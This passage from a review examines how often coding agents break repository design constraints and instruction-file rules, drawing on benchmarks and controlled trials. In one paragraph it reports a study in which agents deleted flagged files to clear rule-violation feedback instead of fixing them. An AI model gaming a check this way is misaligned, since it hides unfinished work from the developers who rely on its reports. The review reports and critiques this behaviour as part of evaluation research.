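| Verified | Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 76.95 | 42.80 | 36.21 | 20.99 | 34.57 |
| Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.75 | 39.17 | 36.67 | 24.17 | 30.00 |
| Verified | Lingxi 1.5, Kimi K2 | 70.25 | 32.64 | 43.39 | 23.97 | 25.62 |

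GPT-5's satisfaction and violation rates may be swapped, because 41.1% of its patches satisfied the constraints, counting both passing and failing patches.

Satisfaction ranged from 32.64% to 50.20%. These figures look low partly because the denominator includes neutral patches. Among patches with at least one applicable constraint, 43% to 57% satisfied all of them.

On the Pro issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their violation rates were less than three percentage points apart. The judge differs from human experts on a fifth of its decisions, so a gap that small is weak evidence that the models differ in how often they violate design rules.

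Patches often passed the tests but broke a constraint in areas such as error handling. In a change to Django's file locking, the constraint was to catch only `BlockingIOError`, which Python raises when an operation would have to wait. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader class, and so could hide unrelated failures.

The four models on the Pro issues violated 377 different constraints between them, but only 35 (9.3%) were violated by all four. Yu and colleagues see these 35 as a shared core that current models systematically miss. For each of the other 342, at least one model produced no violation, so a second attempt with a different model might often avoid the problem.

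### Whether passing tests predicts compliance

Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant association, for any agent, between passing the tests and satisfying the design constraints, which gives teams little basis for using test results as a guide to design. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The highest value was 0.1157, for Lingxi, where 36.5% of the patches that passed the tests satisfied the constraints, compared with 23.6% of those that failed.

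Passing patches may still be slightly more likely to satisfy the constraints. They did so more often than failing patches in six of the seven runs, and each run had only about 250 patches, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

Yu and colleagues write that they excluded neutral constraints from the calculation, but all seven values match the figures in the table when patches with no applicable constraint count as unsatisfied. The results therefore do not show how closely passing the tests and compliance are related among patches to which a constraint did apply. Even so, many patches in every run passed the tests without satisfying the constraints, so a passing test suite does not establish compliance.

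### Giving agents the constraints

In the main runs, the agents never saw the constraints, and a new employee without access to past reviews would break some of them too.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, giving each agent the constraints for its issue and asking it to revise its first patch. This resembles a round of code review, unlike the constraint decay experiments, which included the rules in the task from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.92% to 35.27%. Every model's rate stayed above 30%. Test results got worse for all the models except GPT-5, whose results improved slightly.

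Missing information explains some of the violations, but supplying it removed only about a sixth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's violations. In one case, the constraint required the agent to reuse the project's existing `min` and `max` implementations. The agent recognised this but did not make them the first choice, so its revised code still ran its own version of the logic in some situations. As in RepoReuse, the agent rewrote part of what the project already had despite having the relevant information.

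Some of the improvement may have come from simply having a second attempt, since no comparison group revised its patches without the constraints. Yu and colleagues also compared only violation and pass rates before and after the revision. A patch can stop violating a constraint either by following it or by dropping the code it applies to, in which case the patch counts as neutral.

Agents sometimes remove code in this way. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which agents received feedback about rule violations in pull requests. Some agents deleted a file that the pull request had added instead of repairing it. When the feedback tool's check for such deletions was on, Anthropic's Fable model did this in none of 125 runs and its Sonnet model in 2. With the check off, Fable did it in 17 runs and Sonnet in 29.

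### Whether human patches would do better

SWE-Shield has no satisfaction rate for human patches, so it is unclear how far agents fall short of people. Yu and colleagues examined some developer-approved fixes and found that not all fully followed the relevant constraints.

DesignHunter's method also suggests that human first drafts would often fail. It counts a suggestion as adopted only if the contributor's first version went against it. So when a constraint comes from the review of the fix itself, the person who wrote the fix also broke that constraint until a reviewer pointed it out. The agents in the main runs had no reviewer. It would be fairer to compare their patches with the first versions that people submitted.

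*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, provides a human baseline for a related question, whether maintainers would merge agents' patches. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 agent patches and 47 human patches without knowing which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their objections were probably minor.

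After adjusting for this baseline, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers rejected patches for code quality, which includes repository standards, but also for bugs that the tests had missed, so the estimate doesn't only measure design violations. The results suggest that maintainers would disagree with each other about some of SWE-Shield's violations, but that this disagreement is too small to explain why they accepted agent patches less often.

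Models may also have seen the human fixes in training. Nearly half of SWE-Shield's issues come from SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and problems with the tests limit SWE-bench Verified's use for measuring frontier models (reported in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Contamination would probably raise agents' scores on SWE-Shield, because a model that reproduces the reviewed human fix is likely to satisfy the constraints as well.

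### Newer models and automatic scoring

Later benchmarks have tested newer models, and two of them replace most or all of the judging with automatic checks. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes constraints from real review comments and transfers them to other repositories where they also make sense. The researchers introduced a bug in each repository and wrote one test for the bug and another for the constraint. In one of the 303 tasks, a data library has to raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the constraint requires the error message to name that type. For every task, they confirmed that one patch fixes the bug but breaks the constraint and another passes both tests.

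Each model attempted the tasks with and without a description of the constraint. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Bug fixed, not told | Bug fixed, told | Fixes that met the constraint, not told | Fixes that met the constraint, told | Both right, not told | Both right, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 50.7 | 64.2 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
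| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

The results are similar to those of SWE-Shield's guidance experiment. The description helped, but nearly 30% of GPT-5.5's working fixes still broke a constraint the model had been given. GPT-5.4-mini also fixed fewer bugs with the description, so its share of fully correct patches rose by only 3.3 percentage points.

These results do not rely on a language model to judge each patch, but the benchmark's tasks are not representative of ordinary work. Each task has a plausible fix that breaks the constraint, which makes violations more likely. Half involve error behaviour, and few involve anything like a rule about which folder may contain a query.

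In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models on 121 tasks and found that compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. They took 160 norms from sources in the repositories, such as contribution guides, configuration and existing code, so an agent could in principle find them. Without extra guidance, the models followed 88% to 96% of the norms on runtime behaviour, interfaces, compatibility and dependencies, but only 25% to 34% of those on tests, documentation, changelogs, style and typing. In about a third of all cases, the task description stated the norm at least in part. For norms that it left out, compliance was 43% to 52%, and a generated guide to each repository's norms raised this to 50% to 61%.

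Despite the high figure for behaviour, patches can contain mistakes that tests miss. In Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, the existing code repairs certain malformed characters if the encoder rejects them, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek V4 Flash's patch passed all 18 functional checks, but it added a second way to encode text that called the same encoder without the repair step.

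*ANCHOR* (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, against checklists of engineering constraints. In the Cline harness, the model failed at least one item in 81% of tasks. This figure is not comparable with SWE-Shield's violation rates, because a single missed item counts as a failure and longer checklists make a miss more likely. *ANCHOR* also compared GPT-5.3-Codex in two harnesses. The model completed almost the same share of tasks in both (37.4% in OpenCode and 37.7% in Cline), but it met every constraint in 12.3% of tasks in OpenCode and 9.2% in Cline.

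## Architectural rules stated in the task: the constraint decay experiments

If a developer writes an architectural rule into the task, the agent is certain to receive it. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) used such tasks to measure how well agents' code works as architectural requirements accumulate. In most of the tasks, the agent had to build the same web backend (the part of an application that runs on a server and answers requests) from scratch, with the same interface and tests. Only the requirements on how to build the backend changed. Agents passed fewer tests as the requirements grew, a decline Dente and colleagues call constraint decay.

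The experiment's structural checks suggest that agents mostly built what the rules described, but that their code worked less well. The name "constraint decay" could suggest instead that agents gradually stop following the rules.

### One task with every requirement

The backend is for Conduit, a blogging site that open-source developers have implemented in many frameworks. Each prompt begins with about 500 lines of OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web APIs. These lines define 19 endpoints for users, articles, comments, tags and profiles. The prompt then names one of eight web frameworks, four in Python and four in JavaScript, and adds zero to three structural requirements.

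One requirement is a layered architecture. Routes handle web requests, services contain the business logic, repositories read and write stored data, and models describe things like articles and users. Each layer has its own folder and may depend only on the layer below it. Another requirement is a specific database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL. The last is a particular object-relational mapping (ORM) library, which lets a program treat database rows as ordinary objects instead of using handwritten SQL queries.

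One of the hardest tasks combines the Flask framework with layers, PostgreSQL and the ORM library SQLAlchemy. A solution might handle a reader marking an article as a favourite like this (shortened):

```python
# routes/articles.py
@app.post("/api/articles/<slug>/favorite")
def favorite(slug):
    return {"article": article_service.favorite(current_user(), slug)}

# services/article_service.py
def favorite(user, slug):
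    article = article_repository.find(slug)
    article_repository.add_favorite(article, user)
    return article.to_dict(user)

# repositories/article_repository.py
def find(slug):
    return session.query(Article).filter_by(slug=slug).one()

# models/article.py
class Article(Base):
    __tablename__ = "articles"
    id = Column(Integer, primary_key=True)
    slug = Column(String, unique=True)
```

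A task may or may not include the layers. It may also leave the database open, name one of the two databases, or name a database and an ORM library. These options make ten combinations for each framework and 80 tasks in all.

### How the experiment checks behaviour and structure

To check behaviour, a program starts the finished server, sends it 32 requests in a fixed order and tests 291 assertions about the replies. One assertion might be that an article's `favorited` field changes from false to true. The main measure is the share of assertions that pass. Later requests depend on earlier ones, for example because they need the token the server issued at login, so one early bug can make many assertions fail.

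To check structure, three other programs search the agent's code for patterns without running it:

- The architecture check looks for at least three of the four layers as separate folders, and for imports that go upwards, such as a repository importing from a route.
- The database check looks for signs of the required database and of the other one.
- The ORM check looks for signs of the required library.

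If a run fails any check that applies, Dente and colleagues set its test score to zero.

These checks are lenient. A route that imports directly from a repository skips the service layer and breaks the rule in the prompt, but the architecture check only flags imports in the other direction. It would also miss `import psycopg` in a routes folder, which the library project's `db/` rule is meant to prevent. Dente and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could import SQLAlchemy and still write raw SQL.

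### The fall in passed assertions

The models date from 2025 and early 2026. They ran in mini-SWE-agent or in OpenHands, an open-source agent platform. The table shows the eight combinations of harness and model that passed more than half of the assertions on the bare tasks. All figures are percentages of assertions passed, and the last column leaves out the penalty for failing a structural check:

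| Harness | Model | No requirements | One | Two | Three | Three, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5-mini | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
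| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| | Average | 78.1 | 67.2 | 52.9 | 48.5 | 49.7 |

The average fall from the bare task to the fully specified one is 30 percentage points, which is also the figure in Dente and colleagues' abstract for the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026. A month later, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) gave the fall as 27 points. Ghimire and Damian may have used a revised version, but the original data also give 27 if the average includes the three combinations that did badly even on the bare tasks.

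The fall may be smaller across the whole benchmark. To limit costs, Dente and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 on only 16 of the 80 tasks. Those 16 cover four frameworks and use PostgreSQL but never SQLite, which turned out to be easier. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next ran on all 80 tasks, and their average fall was 32 points on the full set but 43 on the 16.

Individual models did not decline steadily either. MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with the layered architecture than without it, and GPT-5.2 gained 21 points when the prompt also required an ORM library. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the library made the intended way of accessing data clearer. There were only four tasks at each level, so the gain could also be due to chance.

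An agent can pass most assertions without finishing the backend. With all three requirements, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands passed 78.6% of assertions, but it passed the whole test suite in only 8.3% of runs.

### Ignored rules or a harder task

The average fall is 29.6 points with the penalty for failing a structural check and 28.4 points without it, so the penalty accounts for about one point. It would account for much of the fall if agents had often ignored the requirements and written working code in their own way.

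The causes of failure support this. Dente and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the failed runs of two models in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 attributed two of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failures and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28 to a violated constraint.

This shows that most of the fall came from code that didn't work rather than from working code with the wrong structure. It doesn't measure how often agents broke the rules, because a run whose server never started can't lose points for badly organised code, and the lenient checks miss some violations.

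To see which requirements caused the most trouble, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one of them:

| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 |
| SQLite | −14.3 |
| Layered architecture | −9.1 |
| SQLAlchemy | −1.5 |
| Sequelize (the ORM library for JavaScript) | −0.6 |

Requiring a database gives the agent more work to do as well as a rule to follow. The bare prompt doesn't mention a database, so an agent could keep every article in memory while the server runs and still pass all the tests. Once the prompt requires PostgreSQL, the agent has to create tables, open connections and write queries, any of which it can get wrong. A fairer baseline would require the data to survive a restart without saying how to store it.

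The nine-point drop for the layered architecture is better evidence that architectural rules themselves lower performance, because layers add no new functions for users. They do spread the same behaviour over more files that have to fit together. The two ORM effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but the agent already had to use a database in these comparisons, so they show only that switching from SQL to an ORM library made little difference.

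*ANCHOR* found almost the opposite with newer models working on existing repositories. Its constraints mostly concern which files to change, the order of work, testing and reporting. Adding them raised the share of tasks completed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and harness. Yet even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, missed at least one constraint in most tasks. An agent can skip an instruction to reproduce a bug first and still fix the bug, with no effect on the tests, but it can't follow an instruction to use PostgreSQL without writing the code for it. A drop in test results is therefore a poor measure of whether agents follow rules.

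Models may also miss some rules when given a longer list. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on general instructions rather than code. The fitted rate at which models met each constraint fell from 72% with one constraint to about 30% with twelve. Dente and colleagues never combined more than three structural requirements, so their results provide little evidence about projects with dozens of rules.

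### Frameworks and errors in the data layer

The choice of framework mattered about as much as the structural requirements. These figures are percentages of assertions passed over all levels. The average covers GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and the much weaker Qwen3-235B, each in both harnesses:

| Framework | Average | GPT-5-mini in OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-Next in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
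| Express | 51.4 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| Koa | 50.7 | 85.0 | 66.4 |
| Flask | 49.3 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| aiohttp | 38.4 | 64.3 | 48.0 |
| Fastify | 31.7 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| Django | 25.4 | 66.5 | 32.1 |
| FastAPI | 24.2 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
| Hono | 18.5 | 15.9 | 54.0 |

Dente and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each framework leaves implicit. Express, Koa and Flask are small and explicit, while Django relies on conventions and FastAPI derives its validation rules from type annotations. This explanation fits only some of the results. Hono resembles Express but came last, probably because it needs an adapter to run on an ordinary server. Qwen3-Coder-Next also did far better with FastAPI than with Django.

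A single default setting can lower a framework's score. Fastify by default rejects POST requests with an empty body, which caused half of MiniMax-M2.5's 20 logic errors (failures where the server started but behaved incorrectly).

Logic errors made up about 71% of failed runs for both models that Dente and colleagues analysed. Most of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors fell into two areas, the data layer and login tokens. Queries that returned the wrong results caused 25.5% of its logic errors, and crashes in the database or ORM code caused another 21.2%. Together, these data-layer errors accounted for about a third of all its failed runs. Mistakes with login tokens caused 22.6% of its logic errors. For MiniMax-M2.5, the data layer caused 30% of logic errors, and Fastify's default caused more.

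### Adding a feature to an existing backend

Most development does not start from an empty folder, so Dente and colleagues also made 20 tasks from five existing Conduit backends. They removed one or more features, such as comments, and asked the agent to restore them. The removed code ranged from about 160 to 2,600 lines. All five backends already had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, but the prompt did not mention these, so the agent had to work them out from the code.

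The share of runs that passed the whole test suite ranged from 13.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 55.0% for GPT-5.2, both in OpenHands. Dente and colleagues conclude that the difficulties persist when agents must infer constraints from existing code and respect them. The results support only part of this conclusion. They show that the tasks were hard, but there was no version without the architecture for comparison. The structural checks also did not run, so an agent could have put a query in the wrong layer and still received full marks.

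### Whether the format of the guidance matters

Dente and colleagues varied the number of requirements but kept their format the same. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, gave agents the same architecture in five formats.

The system was a task-management backend with seven components. Its services could not call each other directly and had to communicate through an event bus, a component that passes messages between them. The formats were:

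- ordinary prose
- diagrams in the text notation Mermaid, with numbered constraints and ADRs
- the same material plus an OpenAPI description
- C4, a hierarchical model of the system's parts
- TypeScript interfaces with explicit import rules.

Six models each built the system three times from each format, for 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing the format. The scores are averages of its ratings for architectural adherence, completeness, code quality and constraint compliance:

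| Format | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8.42 | 7.33 | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.83 | 5.75 |
| Mermaid | 8.50 | 7.17 | 6.42 | 6.92 | 6.42 | 6.00 |
| OpenAPI | 8.42 | 6.58 | 7.25 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| C4 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 6.42 | 6.75 | 6.67 | 6.83 |
| TypeScript | 8.42 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 6.83 | 4.50 | 6.67 |
| Best minus worst | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.42 | 1.08 |

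Canedo concludes that structured formats help weaker models most and recommends prose for the strongest because it costs less. The results for the two Claude models fit this well. A separate import checker found ten violations in Haiku's three prose trials, seven of them in one trial, and none in its three TypeScript trials. Sonnet had no violations with prose.

The other models' results give weaker support. Format made slightly more difference to GPT-5 than to GPT-5-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with TypeScript, the format Canedo recommends for weak models. Chance could also explain much of the variation, since each cell had three trials and Sonnet's scores within the Mermaid format ranged from 7.25 to 9.50.

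In Canedo's most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the required routes from prose and 100% from TypeScript. Canedo argues that this difference needs no statistical test. But all the route figures for the two Gemini models are 33%, 67% or 100%, which are the values you would get from three trials that each implemented all the routes or none. If so, the model went from one success in three trials to three in three, which could easily be luck.

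The experiment gives clearer evidence that the prompt has to include the architecture in some form. In three further trials, Sonnet received the same functional requirements without the architecture. It implemented every route but never created an event bus. The judge scored its architectural adherence at 3.00, compared with 7.67 for the prose format. This low score is expected, since Sonnet had not seen the design. But the automated compliance score was still 96.8%, so the perfect compliance scores elsewhere in the experiment are weak evidence that the agents followed the architecture.

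Stating the architecture therefore helped in Canedo's experiment but lowered test scores in Dente and colleagues'. The two results are compatible. Canedo's judge rewarded code for matching the design, while Dente and colleagues mainly measured whether the code worked. Canedo's system also kept all its data in memory, so it had no equivalent of the database requirement that caused the most trouble in the Conduit tasks.

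### Choices that nobody specified

When the prompt leaves the architecture open, the agent still has to choose one. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, illustrated this by having Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. All three versions used the same language model to answer customers:

| Request | Lines of code | Files | Main additions |
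|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from an FAQ | 141 | 2 | FAQ loader, chat handler |
| Return structured data and validate it | 472 | 4 | Validation, retries, fallback replies |
| Use three named tools, such as an account lookup | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, agent loop, SQLite database |

Konrad and colleagues describe the prompts as three ways of expressing the same task and conclude that wording alone produced different architectures. But the prompts also asked for different functions, and a chatbot that can look up accounts needs code that an FAQ bot does not. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same prompt would differ. They call the example an illustration rather than experimental proof.

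As the paper summarises them, none of the prompts specifies a web framework, but all three chatbots used Express. The third prompt doesn't mention a database, but Claude Code added SQLite. Konrad and colleagues argue that such choices get little architectural review because an agent makes many within seconds and delivers them together without recording its reasons. They do not measure how often teams review these choices. They recommend recording agents' choices in ADRs and stating what a prompt will add to the system before the agent generates any code.

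## Controlled trials of instruction files

Dente and colleagues put the architectural rules in the task itself, but developers more often put them in an instruction file. Researchers measure the effect of an instruction file by running the same tasks and changing only that file.

Most of these trials measure either task success, usually by whether the agent's patch passes a set of tests, or compliance with the rules in the file. A patch can do well on one measure and fail the other. For example, a monthly report in the library project could be correct but break a rule by importing `psycopg`.

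### Task success with and without a file

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, needed new tasks for their trial, because none of the repositories in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite had an instruction file written by its developers. They took 138 tasks from pull requests in 12 less popular Python repositories that did have one. Each agent attempted each task once without a file, once with a file that the agent's own setup command had generated, and once with the developers' file. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

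| Harness and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by about 2.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 4%, as reported in the February version of the paper. The gain is not statistically significant, and most of it comes from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model. The other three models gained half a point on average. Generated files lowered the success rate by about 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, which could also be due to chance.

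The files had a clearer effect on cost. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by about 19%, and raised GPT-5.2's cost from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. Agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When Gloaguen and colleagues cut the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

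One reason the generated files didn't help may be that they mostly repeated existing documentation. After the researchers deleted all the other documentation from the repositories, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7%. Descriptions of the architecture didn't help agents find the right code faster. Eight of the 12 developer-written files included an overview of the codebase, but agents took about as many steps to reach the first file changed in the real fix with an instruction file as without one.

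Agents did follow the files, at least on which tools to use. They ran the Python package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. This comparison is partly between different projects, and a project whose file mentions `uv` probably uses `uv` anyway. But agents also used repository-specific tools more often with a file than without one on the same tasks.

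*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code introduces the instruction file with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". This wording causes trouble when the file is out of date.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that poor instruction-following does not explain why success hardly improved. But they didn't check whether the patches followed architectural rules. An instruction to run `uv` is also easier to follow than a dependency rule, because the agent doesn't have to understand how the project is structured.

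### Faster runs on small pull requests

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that an agent used with and without a project's AGENTS.md. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, redid 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories under both conditions. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and median output fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Median input tokens rose by 3.41%.

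Lulla and colleagues checked 50 of the results to confirm that the agent had made real changes, but they didn't test whether the code was correct. Their finding that instruction files made agents faster is therefore compatible with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that the files left success about the same.

The results on effort are harder to reconcile. One study found that instruction files reduced effort and the other found that they increased it. Both used closely related models in the same harness, but their tasks and files differed. Lulla and colleagues used pull requests of at most 100 changed lines, and only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues used tasks of up to 1,973 changed lines and did not select files by content. A file can save an agent searching but also give it extra work, such as more testing,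 so the net effect may depend on the project.

The measures also differed. Cost in dollars includes input tokens, so a long instruction file can make a run more expensive even if the agent writes less. But GPT-5.2 also took more steps and used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, so the charge for input explains only part of the disagreement.

A smaller trial, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), shows one way a file might save time without affecting success. It included tasks from opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average run was about ten minutes shorter with the file. The result comes from only five tasks and isn't statistically significant. In a second repository,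 where the tests were fast, runs took slightly longer with the file.

Across all of Khatri's tasks, the success rate hardly changed, rising from 53.3% to 55.6% for Claude Code and falling from 58.8% to 56.9% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The trial had only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, too few to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that a trial this size would miss even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time.

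### Length, position and contradictions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) directly measured whether agents followed an instruction in a CLAUDE.md file. The file required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for a code-audit system, and a program checked each function for it. Agents working without the file wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so its appearance elsewhere must be due to the instruction.

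The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Most used Sonnet 4.6 on five tasks in a TypeScript web project, and these are the results for that group:

| What McMillan varied | Versions | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
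| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that length and contradictions had no effect. For position and the number of files, the trial could have missed differences smaller than about six points.

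McMillan measured compliance with only one rule, so the result for length doesn't show that agents can follow 500 lines of rules. The result for contradictions is also limited, because the contradictory text banned all comments inside functions except documentation but didn't mention `@tracked`. A model could therefore treat the marker as an exception to a general style rule. A file that explicitly banned `@tracked` would be a harder test.

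The task and the model affected compliance more than the file's structure did. Compliance ranged from 45.1% when agents refactored a sidebar to 84.4% when they built a button. With the same 250-line file, Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%.

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. On average, each function had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment than the one before. At that rate, compliance that starts at 70% (odds of 70/30 ≈ 2.33) would fall to about 57% ten functions later (odds of 2.33 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.31).

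That average combines very different results across tasks. The odds fell by about 17% per function while agents built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% during the sidebar refactoring, but had no overall trend in a user login task. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but 55.0% of later functions still had the comment, so agents had not simply forgotten the rule.

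Compliance also varied with the type of code. In the dashboard task, it fell in component files from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but stayed high in page and layout files. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis, having not set out to test for it, and does not settle on a cause. Each session ran from a single prompt, so the trial can't show how compliance changes over a long conversation.

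McMillan detected no relationship between compliance and task success after accounting for differences between tasks. This is unsurprising, because a comment doesn't affect how the code runs.

For the same reason, the compliance rates don't apply to architectural rules. An agent can add `// @tracked` without understanding the project, whereas the `db/` rule may require it to write a new function in another folder and call it from the report. Agents also satisfy some ordinary rules without having seen them. In *TellOnce* (2026), six models satisfied 31.6% of users' applicable preferences when given no written rules and 55.0% when given the full list. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines compliance with developers' own instructions in real commits.

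### Prohibitions and positive advice

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested which kinds of rules raise task success. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. They chose tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts, so that rules could raise or lower the success rate. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules and 56.9% to 63.8% with rules, depending on which of seven sets it was given. Rule files picked at random from GitHub did as well as a set of best practices, at 63.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of rules makes the model work more carefully.

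None of the seven gains was significant on its own, so the argument depends on all seven being positive. A simpler explanation is that all seven sets of rules were compared with the same baseline run, and that run happened to score low. In the next experiment, three runs without rules averaged 60.3%, which is higher than four of the seven sets scored.

The paper's title comes from a further test on 35 tasks. Zhang and colleagues started with 18 rules and removed one at a time. Success fell by more than five points when they removed any of these three:

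- Do not refactor unrelated code (20.0 points)
- Do not install new dependencies (8.6 points)
- Do not modify unrelated files (5.7 points).

Removing the advice to read the test files, follow the existing code style, handle edge cases or preserve backward compatibility raised the score by more than five points. The other 11 rules made little difference. All the helpful rules were prohibitions, and all the harmful ones were instructions to do something.

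A change of 5.7 points is only two of the 35 tasks. Only the rule about refactoring had a significant effect by itself, and that effect was not significant after correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern also disappears if a rule has to change success by ten points to count. In another test, the agent received one rule at a time on 17 tasks it could normally solve. The ban on new dependencies was among the worst rules in that test, with four failures, although it had seemed helpful as part of the full set.

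The benchmark may also favour prohibitions. Its tests reward narrow fixes, which a ban on unrelated changes encourages. Following a project's code style takes effort but doesn't improve test results, even if the maintainers would prefer the code. Zhang and colleagues measured only success, so they can't say whether the agent followed any of these rules.

The results are also weak evidence about a project's own architecture, because the researchers left out project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the rules they had collected. The rules they tested were general recommendations, such as using the repository pattern (a common way to separate data access from other code). Among five types of rule sets, architecture rules had the lowest success rate, at 53.4%, and rules about tools and process had the highest, at 63.8%, but the difference wasn't significant.

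*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), a trial that measured compliance with different wordings of the same policy, had different results. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5, or gpt-oss-120b in the Qwen Code harness, followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct instructions. Compliance was also lower with conditional wording. In Claude Code with Opus 5, it was 64.2%, compared with 78.0% for direct instructions. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time regardless of wording.

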